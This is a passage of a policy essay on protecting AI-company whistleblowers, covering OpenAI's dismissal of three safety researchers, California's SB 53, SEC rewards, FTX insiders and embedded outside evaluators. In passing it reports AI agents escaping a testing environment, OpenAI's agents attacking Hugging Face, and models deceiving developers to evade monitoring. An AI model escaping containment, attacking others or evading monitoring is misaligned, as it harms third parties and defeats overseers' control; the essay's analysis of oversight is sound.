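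On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. They also say Balesni acted in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. The three deny leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

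The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. The last request includes clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### OpenAI's reply, and what remains in dispute

OpenAI answered on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the problem. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It was also finalising contracts with outside assessors, according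 to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

OpenAI's position is easy to defend if the facts are as it describes them. A company that invites an evaluator in can still limit what its staff hand over, and some information could help an attacker whatever the employee's motives. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Publishing the evidence might reveal those details again. Hostility to talk of slowing down doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these three, because although Wang coined the term "pacing", 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter that made it popular.

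The researchers' case rests partly on the coincidence that all three lost their jobs in the same week, for what they say were three different reasons. They had together started a well-known position paper on monitoring AI reasoning, and two had just worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. These facts don't prove that the stated reasons were a pretext. A leak inquiry might have examined all three and found a separate breach by each, though investigators who search hard enough may find something against anyone.

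Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, that they worked on safety, or that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang says she opened the e-mail. The public cannot check much else, because OpenAI has not released its evidence or the rules it says the three broke, and METR declined to comment.

### Would California law protect them?

The three researchers were probably covered employees under SB 53. Balesni tested whether models were misaligned, and both he and Korbak worked on monitoring. One of the law's critical safety incidents involves a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, so their work addressed that risk directly. Wang's case is a little less certain because OpenAI could argue that she coordinated safety work without being responsible for assessing any risk, but her role co-leading the safety cases programme would be a good counterargument.

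A much bigger problem is that METR is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists for reports of danger, so talking to it would not count as a protected disclosure. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change this, because METR is not on its list of recipients either.

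Bullock added that the law probably should not protect such disclosures. Any private group can call itself a safety organisation, and a broad protection would let each employee choose who received the company's secrets. METR is a harder case, since OpenAI had asked it to investigate. Bullock wrote before the researchers gave their accounts, and he withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

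The researchers might have a stronger case if they relied on what they told people inside OpenAI. If Korbak warned a manager, or Balesni warned a senior executive, that the company was losing its ability to monitor its models and that this created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, SB 53 could protect that warning. But telling a manager that a monitoring score has fallen is ordinary research, and a court would look for something closer to a warning. An e-mail stating the danger plainly would be stronger evidence than many meetings about it.

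Section 1102.5 protects employees who report lawbreaking even if raising such problems is part of their job, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court held that it also protects them when their employer already knows what they report. Neither point would therefore work as a defense for OpenAI under that section. A court might read SB 53 the same way.

If a researcher could show that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI and set a high standard for meeting it. The company would need to produce the rules, the messages that broke them, and probably some record of how it had treated others who did the same, because alleging a "breach of trust" would not be enough.

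Unless a dismissed researcher had given a legally protected warning, OpenAI would not have to prove any misconduct. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the company could be wrong about what Korbak sent to METR and still have acted lawfully. A researcher who told only METR about a danger might therefore lose a case they could have won if they had also told a manager.

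Wang appears to have the weakest claim under SB 53 because she reported an access error to the executive, not a catastrophic danger. She would need to point to some other warning to use the law. Her account is the easiest to check, though, because OpenAI could compare her requests to the IT department with the time she opened the message.

### When sharing information is the job

Dismissals for mishandling information are hard for outsiders to assess because the evidence is usually confidential, and they are hardest to assess when the employee's job is to share information. If someone in payroll had sent METR a description of OpenAI's testing environment, it would obviously have been a breach. The same file sent by Korbak might have been a breach or exactly what the company wanted from him, depending on what permission he had at the time.

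It may be hard to reconstruct what an employee had permission to share. To explain how agents escaped from a testing environment, he has to describe the environment, and that description would also be useful to an attacker. A manager may have told him to be open with METR without saying how much detail he could give. If the written policy changed during the investigation, a message that was acceptable when he sent it might later look like a violation.

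The job also gives an employer many more opportunities to find a mistake. Suppose that each message to an evaluator has a 1% chance of containing something a strict reader of the rules would object to. The chance of at least one such message is 18% after 20 messages and 87% after 200, so a company that later wants a reason to dismiss the employee who writes to evaluators will probably find one. An employee who never writes to an evaluator does not have this risk.

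But the same calculation partly supports OpenAI, because someone who sends 200 messages is also more likely to reveal something dangerous. Finding a violation is therefore weak evidence of the real reason for a dismissal. How serious the violation was and how the company treated other people who made similar mistakes are better evidence.

An employee who claims retaliation will typically look for colleagues who broke the same rule and kept their jobs. This comparison is often impossible when few people do the job. If fifty people write to evaluators, some have probably sent too much detail and received only a warning, but if only one person does, no colleague's treatment can show whether dismissal was the normal punishment.

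Clear written permission would help both sides. Before an investigation starts, a company could list what its staff may give the evaluator, name someone to decide doubtful cases, and record those decisions. OpenAI has said it agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which include setting out clear rules. Its remaining staff would be better protected if they could read those rules before they next spoke to METR.

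### One contact and the colleagues who remain

Korbak and colleagues describe Korbak as "the technical point of contact" for METR. Other OpenAI employees may well have spoken to METR too, but his role shows how few people can handle a company's communication with its evaluator. If an evaluator's report contained a detail that executives had not expected, they would know whom to ask first. A person in that job cannot rely on anonymity, even at a company with thousands of employees.

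Losing that person can also make the evaluator less effective. METR had six days of access and could not read everything, so it depended on someone who knew which records mattered and what their labels meant. A successor can learn the systems but may be much more careful about mentioning a file that METR did not know to request.

The three researchers say in their letter that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Their account is plausible, but they had an interest in the dispute and had left only a week earlier. No published survey shows how many employees became more reluctant to raise concerns.

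The effect is likely to be greatest among people who do similar work. Three dismissals out of 3,000 employees is one in a thousand, which may not worry someone in sales. But suppose, for illustration, that only ten employees regularly dealt with outside safety organisations. Losing three would remove nearly a third of them, and the other seven would have good reason to think about their own messages. They would also all become more cautious at once, which the formula for independent choices does not account for.

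Testimony from frightened colleagues could help a researcher get a temporary injunction under SB 53, but those colleagues would have to come forward. The researcher would still need to have made a protected disclosure.

### Responses since October

None of the three seems to have announced a lawsuit or a complaint under SB 53, but politicians have already reacted. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep its pause on models in place until there was independent oversight.

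Members of Congress can ask a company for information, but the company may answer only in part. In August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. Both companies replied, but neither was as transparent as the members had asked, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). An insider could have told the members what the replies left out.

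Two official inquiries began at about the time of the dismissals, though neither was about them. California's Attorney General sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation and could be valuable witnesses in either inquiry. Section 1102.5 covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to such inquiries, and also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes they may make such a report. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for this reason, and their letter does not mention the subpoena.

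### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a different course in September 2026 by resigning and warning the public about AI under his own name. NPR describes his warnings about the technology's trajectory as dire, and reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. That attack was already public and involved a rival's agents, so his warning was a judgement about where AI was heading rather than a disclosure of something Anthropic had hidden.

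It had a large effect for a judgement. According to LaCasse, Coxon's resignation largely led three senators to negotiate an AI safety bill. Altman also promised evaluators greater access in the days after Coxon spoke out, although NPR presents the promise as a response to safety concerns in general. OpenAI's agents had already given Congress plenty of reasons to act, so it is difficult to say how much the resignation added.

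Part of its force came from his leaving a well-paid job at a leading developer to say that AI is dangerous, which few people do. Listeners could also reasonably assume that he had seen things they had not, but they could not tell how much of his judgement rested on inside information and how much on arguments available to everyone.

CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* links to a video that calls Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who testified, a "whistleblower". The word fits him well enough in everyday speech, but whistleblower laws would have done little for him. He did not need to hide his name, and Anthropic could not dismiss him because he had already left. The main legal limits on what he could say came from his contracts, because Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement terms does not release former staff from confidentiality.

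This makes resignation a good way to deliver a general warning but a poor way to expose a particular act. Thousands of people know enough about AI to judge that it is moving too fast, and any of them can say so, but only five know that the engineer's company reported a failed test as a pass. If she resigns in protest, her confidentiality agreement could still stop her from explaining why, and the company can say she left over a difference of opinion.

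She could both resign and report the test to the Attorney General. It would be safer to report first, while she is certainly still an employee. Once she had left, she could not see whether the company corrected the result or deleted the log. Four insiders would remain, and the company would choose her replacement.

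## Paying insiders to report: the SEC programme and the FTX fraud

A ban on retaliation can at best restore what the employer took from a whistleblower. The SEC, the US financial regulator, also pays people whose reports lead to large penalties. Payment could especially help a member of a small group, because the employer is more likely to identify them and they are more likely to need the money.

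A reward gives insiders much less reason to report wrongdoing if they took part in it. At FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, nearly all of the few people who knew the company was misusing customers' money had helped to do it, so they had far more to fear from prison than from dismissal.

### How the SEC programme works

Congress created the programme in 2010. To qualify, someone must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Wrongdoers' payments fund the awards. For awards of up to $5 million, the SEC usually pays the full 30% if the whistleblower has done nothing to reduce it.

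The award depends on what the SEC collects, and a company may not be able to pay what it owes. In 2025, one whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but received no payment with the final order because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

A whistleblower can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and the U.S. Code (2012) requires her to have one if she wants to claim an award anonymously. The SEC (2010) proposed that the lawyer certify that they had checked the whistleblower's identity, and that the whistleblower submit her information under penalty of perjury. The SEC can ask the lawyer questions. The whistleblower must reveal her name to the SEC before it pays her, but her employer need not learn it from the SEC. The lawyer cannot protect her anonymity if the report describes something that only five people saw.

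Two insiders can also report together and share an award. In 2025, joint whistleblowers who exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project received more than $4.5 million. Joint reporting is an advantage for a small group because the SEC gets two accounts that support each other. An insider who waits for a colleague to report first may get little or nothing, since the SEC considers timing when it divides an award. The reward therefore makes insiders less tempted to stay silent and leave reporting to somebody else, as people do in the volunteer's dilemma.

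The rules are harder on people who took part in the wrongdoing. The U.S. Code (2023) forbids an award to anyone convicted of a related crime. Other participants can receive one, but the SEC may reduce it, as it did in four cases in 2025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, the SEC also does not count sanctions against the whistleblower, or against a company whose liability is based substantially on conduct that the whistleblower "directed, planned, or initiated".

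Suppose an AI company misleads investors about a failed safety test and pays a $10 million penalty. An engineer who entered the false result on her manager's orders could receive up to $3 million for reporting the fraud, though the SEC might reduce the award. The manager who gave the order would probably receive nothing, because the whole penalty resulted from his plan. Most people in a fraud involving hundreds are following instructions, but a much larger share of a group of five may have helped plan it. The programme also gives nobody immunity from prosecution.

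### Tips and awards

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275 others. Excluding the tips from those two people, that is about three awards for every thousand tips. This rate is rough, because cases take years and most of the awards were for earlier tips. An insider who has test logs should also have much better odds than an investor who only suspects something.

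In the year to September 2026 the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). That was up from 2025 but below the totals of $255 million for 2024 and $600 million for 2023 reported in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

A few very large awards account for most of the money. Whistleblower Network News reported that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded in 2026 by August. Of the 25 recipients, 14 got less than $500,000. One of the top three received $50 million, but an insider deciding whether to risk a career would be unwise to count on an award that large.

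### Do rewards bring more insiders forward?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010), which traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

The three economists also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the proceeds. Healthcare fraud often falls under the Act because the government pays for so much medical care, while most other frauds in the study did not.

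Healthcare differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards. Billing staff, for instance, may see fraud there that only senior accountants would see in another business. The study also includes only discovered frauds. But the gap is large, and rewards would explain it well, because employees who reported fraud risked their careers. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

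A reward that makes each insider more willing to report should matter most in a small group. If it raises each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 15%, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report rises from 23% to 56% among five insiders, but only from 92% to nearly 100% among fifty. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large companies and did not count how many people knew about each fraud, so their results cannot confirm this.

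Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at individual whistleblowers in more detail. They drew 30 names at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each, they recorded 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work.

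Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57% clearly suffered retaliation, or 67% if cases with unclear evidence are included. At least 87% seem to have had moral motives, often alongside others. Money was a motive for 27%, although only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Only 13% (four people) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them, including Reality Winner, later lost it.

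These whistleblowers mostly came from very large organisations, with a median of about 38,000 employees, a figure Beri and Baker partly estimated from size bands. This does not show how many insiders each case had, since only a few people in a huge agency may know a secret. But it makes the sample a poor guide to a company with hardly any staff, where a whistleblower could not move to another department or find a sympathetic manager elsewhere in the company.

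Beri and Baker could also sample only known cases, and the lists over-represent people whose reports succeeded and became famous. They would omit people who stayed silent or whose employers paid them to leave quietly, as well as most people who reported anonymously and were never found out. The 13% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure mainly to the sampling and to the stress that whistleblowers were under.

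Two other results are directly relevant to small groups. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing, so participants do sometimes report it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a reward that depends on a successful case is worth little to someone with that doubt.

### Who knew at FTX

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. FTX told customers that it would not use their money, but many of them were paying into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's software also gave Alameda privileges that ordinary customers lacked. Alameda could run a negative balance of up to $65 billion and was exempt from the automatic process that closed other customers' losing positions. It spent customers' money on investments, property, donations and loan repayments, and about $8 billion was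 missing by the time FTX collapsed.

A bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Robert J. Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX's collapse. In *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), he concluded from those investigations and the trial evidence that only a small group of executives had taken part in the core fraud. Four people were convicted of it: Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Other employees knew some of what was happening. The table combines Cleary's findings with testimony from Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial.

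| Person | Role | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Wang | Co-founder and technology chief | Wrote code that let Alameda overdraw its account | 2019 |
| Caroline Ellison | Head of Alameda | Alameda was repaying lenders with customers' money | June 2022 |
| Adam Yedidia | Software developer | Alameda owed FTX's customers about $8 billion | June 2022 |
| Ryne Miller | General counsel of FTX's US business | Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation | Summer 2022 |
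| Can Sun | General counsel of FTX's main business | Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation | August or September 2022 |
| Nishad Singh | Head of engineering | How many billions Alameda owed | September 2022 |

Miller and Sun knew about the exemption, but investigators found no evidence that either knew before November that Alameda was using it to take customers' money. Sun testified that he learned this from Singh on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy filing. Investigators interviewed nine legal and compliance employees and found them generally isolated from the misconduct.

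Yedidia came closest to discovering the fraud by accident. He found the $8 billion debt while fixing a software fault and asked Bankman-Fried, an old friend he lived with, whether things were all right. Bankman-Fried said the company was no longer "bulletproof" but should recover, and Yedidia accepted this. He knew the size of the debt but not that Alameda could not repay it. He resigned in November, when he learned that Alameda had spent customers' deposits.

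Anyone who knew of the exemption and had read what FTX was telling investors could have reported a suspected securities fraud, even without knowing about the missing money. The SEC later alleged that Bankman-Fried had misled investors about Alameda's privileges. A company lawyer, however, would have had to consider the duty of confidentiality to the client before reporting.

### Why the four did not report

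Ellison, Wang and Singh could not have reported the fraud without admitting their own part in it. Wang and Singh had worked on the code, and Ellison had sent lenders a false balance sheet. A law against dismissal would not have helped them, because each risked many years in prison.

They also had reason to think that a report would hurt the customers it was meant to help. Alameda could not return the money at once, but it might have done so later if its investments recovered and customers did not all ask for it together. News of the shortfall would make them rush to withdraw. Singh testified that after confronting Bankman-Fried in September he thought about leaving, but feared that his departure would bring the company down. He also stood to lose a fortune, which gave him a motive to believe this, but the fear was not foolish, since FTX failed within days when customers rushed to withdraw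 in early November.

Ellison told Alameda's staff the truth on 9 November, after FTX had stopped most withdrawals. When asked who had known, she named herself, Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh. By then none of them could protect themselves by staying silent, because investigators would soon have the company's records. Ellison and Wang pleaded guilty in December under agreements to cooperate with prosecutors, and Singh did so in February. All three testified against Bankman-Fried, whom the judge sentenced to 25 years in prison. Ellison received two years, and Wang and Singh avoided prison.

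Insiders therefore benefited from talking only when it was too late to help FTX's customers. An insider who had gone to prosecutors in June 2022 might well have received a similar deal, but could not have known that in advance. An SEC award would have been a poor substitute, because a convicted insider could not have received one, and even an innocent insider could have claimed only a share of whatever the SEC collected from a company whose money was gone.

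### The people FTX paid

Employees outside the inner circle did raise concerns, and FTX responded by paying them. Investigators found more than $25 million in settlements with seven people who had alleged various kinds of wrongdoing. They found no sign that the company had properly investigated any of the complaints. FTX kept no list of complaints, so the investigators had to read its severance agreements to find out who had complained.

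One employee of FTX's US business alleged market manipulation and insider trading after less than two months in a job that paid $200,000 a year. FTX settled for $1.8 million, equal to nine years' salary. It then hired the employee's lawyers on a five-year contract at more than $200,000 a month. The only work they produced under that contract before the bankruptcy was a three-page memo written by a non-lawyer.

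A lawyer at Alameda complained about governance and about the firm handling customer funds without the necessary licence. FTX's chief compliance officer, Daniel Friedberg, dismissed the lawyer, who received $2 million after less than three months at the firm. A compliance employee who warned of weak controls on money laundering also lost their job within months, and received about three times their annual salary.

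Cleary reports that the largest settlement, worth more than $16 million, went to an executive who had written to Bankman-Fried that the company was misleading regulators and investors. Brett Harrison, the former president of FTX's US business, disputes this account. He wrote on social media that he had received no such sum and made no settlement beyond his exit agreement, according to DL News. He said his concerns were about management and the company's ability to keep its promises to investors, not crime. He also suggested that the examiner had put a value on shares that later became worthless. If he is right, FTX paid the others a total of about $9 million.

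Only one of the complaints Cleary describes alleged that FTX mixed customers' money with its own, the misuse central to the fraud. Investigators later concluded that FTX had dismissed the employee who complained for inappropriate conduct. The dismissal may have been justified, but the allegation was correct, and FTX could have checked it against its bank records.

FTX could pay insiders more than the SEC usually does, and much sooner. Most people who received SEC awards in the first ten months or so of fiscal 2026 got less than $500,000, typically after years of waiting, while FTX paid a new employee $1.8 million. Under Rule 21F-17, a settlement could not lawfully have stopped the people FTX paid from going to the SEC afterwards, but someone with $2 million and a new job to find has little reason to start a long investigation.

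### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency means reduced punishment, or none, for the first participant who confesses and helps prove the case against the others. Competition authorities use it against cartels, in which a few companies secretly agree on prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company to report a cartel, if it meets certain conditions. The second company to report can get at most a lighter sentence.

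In a cartel, as in FTX's inner circle, everyone who knows about the crime is guilty of it. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated from 20 years of US cases that the leniency policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and cut the formation rate by 59%. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so these figures depend on his model of how cartels behave.

An example shows why leniency suits a small complicit group. Suppose five people have committed a fraud, each faces ten years in prison if it comes out, and investigators have a 20% chance of discovering it on their own. Each would serve two years on average by staying silent and ten by confessing without leniency, so nobody confesses, and a law protecting their jobs would not change that.

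If the first to confess goes free, each of the five can avoid a one-in-five risk of ten years in prison, an expected sentence of two years. Each must also worry that another will confess first. If each of the other four has a 10% chance of confessing, the chance that the fraud comes out rises from 20% to 48%, and the expected sentence for staying silent rises to almost five years. With only one other participant, the chance is 28%, so the fear of coming second is weaker in a very small group, particularly among close friends. Leniency can still work there, because even a lone wrongdoer would prefer no punishment to a one-in-five risk of ten years.

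But the participant with the most evidence may also be the guiltiest, and letting that person go free would be hard to justify to the victims. The Justice Department's cartel policy therefore excludes a company that clearly led the cartel or forced others to join. People might also join a fraud more readily if they knew they could escape punishment by confessing later. Immunity must therefore be available only to the first person to confess, so that nobody can rely on getting it.

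People also need to be able to rely on the promise before they come forward. In 2024 the federal prosecutors' office that had convicted Bankman-Fried announced a pilot programme to offer non-prosecution agreements to some participants who told it about crimes it had not discovered. A chief executive could not use the programme, but an engineer in Singh's position might have been able to.

Leniency is useful only if the participants face punishment. If an AI company's managers falsified a safety test, SB 53 could impose a civil penalty on the company but would not send the managers to prison, so under that law alone they would have nothing to gain from confessing. If they had also used the result to deceive investors, they could face criminal charges for fraud, and an offer of leniency might persuade one of them to talk.

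### What a reward would be worth at an AI company

SB 53 pays no rewards. If California added them on the SEC's terms, a 30% award from the law's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000. But a single maximum penalty would not qualify the engineer for an award, because the SEC's rule requires sanctions of more than $1 million.

In the earlier example, her expected loss from reporting was $6.4 million, because the company might stop her from selling her shares. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that her report will lead to a penalty, the reward is worth $75,000 to her. For the reward to cover her expected loss, the penalty would have to be about $85 million.

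European fines could reach that level. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, and a 30% share would be $180 million. A fine of about a seventh of the maximum would be enough to cover the engineer's expected loss. A start-up with five people and few customers could still be fined up to €15 million, although it might be unable to pay. However, neither the AI Act nor the Whistleblower Directive gives reporters a share of the fine, so these awards are hypothetical.

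| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, company with $20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $600 million |
| 30% of the maximum | $300,000 | $180 million |
| Value at a one-in-four chance | $75,000 | $45 million |
| Does the law pay a reward? | No | No |

An American engineer does have some chance of a reward under existing law. If her company used the false test result to raise money, she could report it to the SEC. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the year to September 2026, or about $4.7 million for each of the 235 standalone cases it filed. A 30% share of that average would be $1.4 million, but a case against a leading AI developer could be far larger. If the company had also used the test result to sell the model to a federal agency, the False Claims Act might apply too. Beri and Baker say a reporter usually receives 15% to 25% under that act.

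Beri and Baker recommend that an AI programme pay whistleblowers a higher percentage of penalties than the SEC does, unless the penalties are large enough to make up for a lower percentage. They draw on the economist Yehonatan Givati's finding that the best reward rises with what the company gains from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Both are high in AI, where a lead over rivals could be worth billions and researchers earn exceptional salaries. The reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise the company and an employee could arrange a violation, have the employee report it and split the profit. This scheme would be easiest to organise in a company of five.

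An AI programme would also need a rule on whether safety staff could claim awards. The SEC's statute denies awards to people who learn of a violation through a legally required audit of a company's accounts, and Beri and Baker suggest that people already paid to find wrongdoing may not need the same incentive. If an AI law copied this exclusion for safety testing, it might rule out everyone who had seen a failed test. A large company might still have other witnesses, but there may be none if only five insiders knew. A better rule would let safety staff claim if they had first reported internally and the company had done nothing within a fixed time.

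### False reports and moral motives

The first common objection is that rewards attract false reports. They clearly attract useless ones, such as the 12,000 tips that two people sent the SEC in a year. In 2025, the SEC barred five people from seeking further awards for repeatedly making frivolous claims. But a bad tip earns nothing unless it leads to a penalty, so the main harm is the time needed to read it. Beri and Baker note that critics consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small for the number of tips it receives.

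False reports that succeed would do more harm. Givati's work suggests that if companies expect penalties whether or not they obey the law, they have less reason to obey it. A report from one member of a group of five is difficult to check if the other four are loyal to the company, but AI safety tests usually leave logs, and a regulator can often run the test again. The regulator should not penalise a company on one paid witness's word alone.

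A second objection is that money displaces moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty may be put off if colleagues will assume she did it for the money. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that experiments conflict on this but that rewards make people more likely to report overall. They also cite a study of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. All could expect a share of the proceeds, but they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. People tend to describe their own motives generously, but the study gives no sign that rewards deter conscientious people.

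Rewards set as a percentage of the penalty may also tempt an insider to wait, because a fraud that grows for another year will probably bring a larger one. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in 2025. A year's delay in reporting a dangerous AI model could matter much more than in most financial cases. A fixed payment for reporting before anyone is hurt would remove the incentive to wait, and it would not depend on a large penalty.

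A reward can also make a lone witness less convincing. The company's lawyers will point out that she stands to gain millions if the court believes her, and she may have no colleague to confirm her account. Bankman-Fried's lawyers attacked Ellison, Wang and Singh similarly, because all three hoped for lighter sentences. The jury convicted him on every count, but it had heard three insiders tell similar stories and had seen supporting documents.

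## Outside evaluators and AI systems as witnesses

If none of five insiders can safely report a false test result, the public needs another witness. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that a developer lets test its models or review its safety claims, and they now work inside some of the leading AI companies. AI agents do much of the companies' work and may see more of it than any employee. The company largely decides what evaluators and agents see and whom they can tell.

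### From testing finished models to working inside

Evaluators used to test most models only when they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that the problem behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face arose too early in development for such tests to catch. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company's procedures. An evaluator who tested the engineer's model after release might find the same danger she did, but would not learn that the company had already found it and published the opposite conclusion.

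Outside evaluators gained more access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

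In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

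The terms differ a good deal, even within one company. The table gives the terms for METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic and for two of the OpenAI pilots. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the METR assessment. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

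| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests and transcripts of earlier runs |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
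| Can it disclose the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is allowed to publish only those about released models. This restriction matters most for a project with few insiders, since such a project may never release its model.

Mowshowitz's verdict seems fair. He welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he doesn't think they fulfill Altman's promise. He also questions how independent Goodfire's role is. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

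Companies have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon's cloud business noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data held by the bank Capital One.

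### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows what an evaluator can add. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

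The public sentence was not false, and it is not clear that any whistleblower law would have covered a report about it, but the difference mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have argued convincingly from the public version that they had. Anthropic's policy entitles at least 200 employees to read the full report, yet the public heard about the issue from an evaluator.

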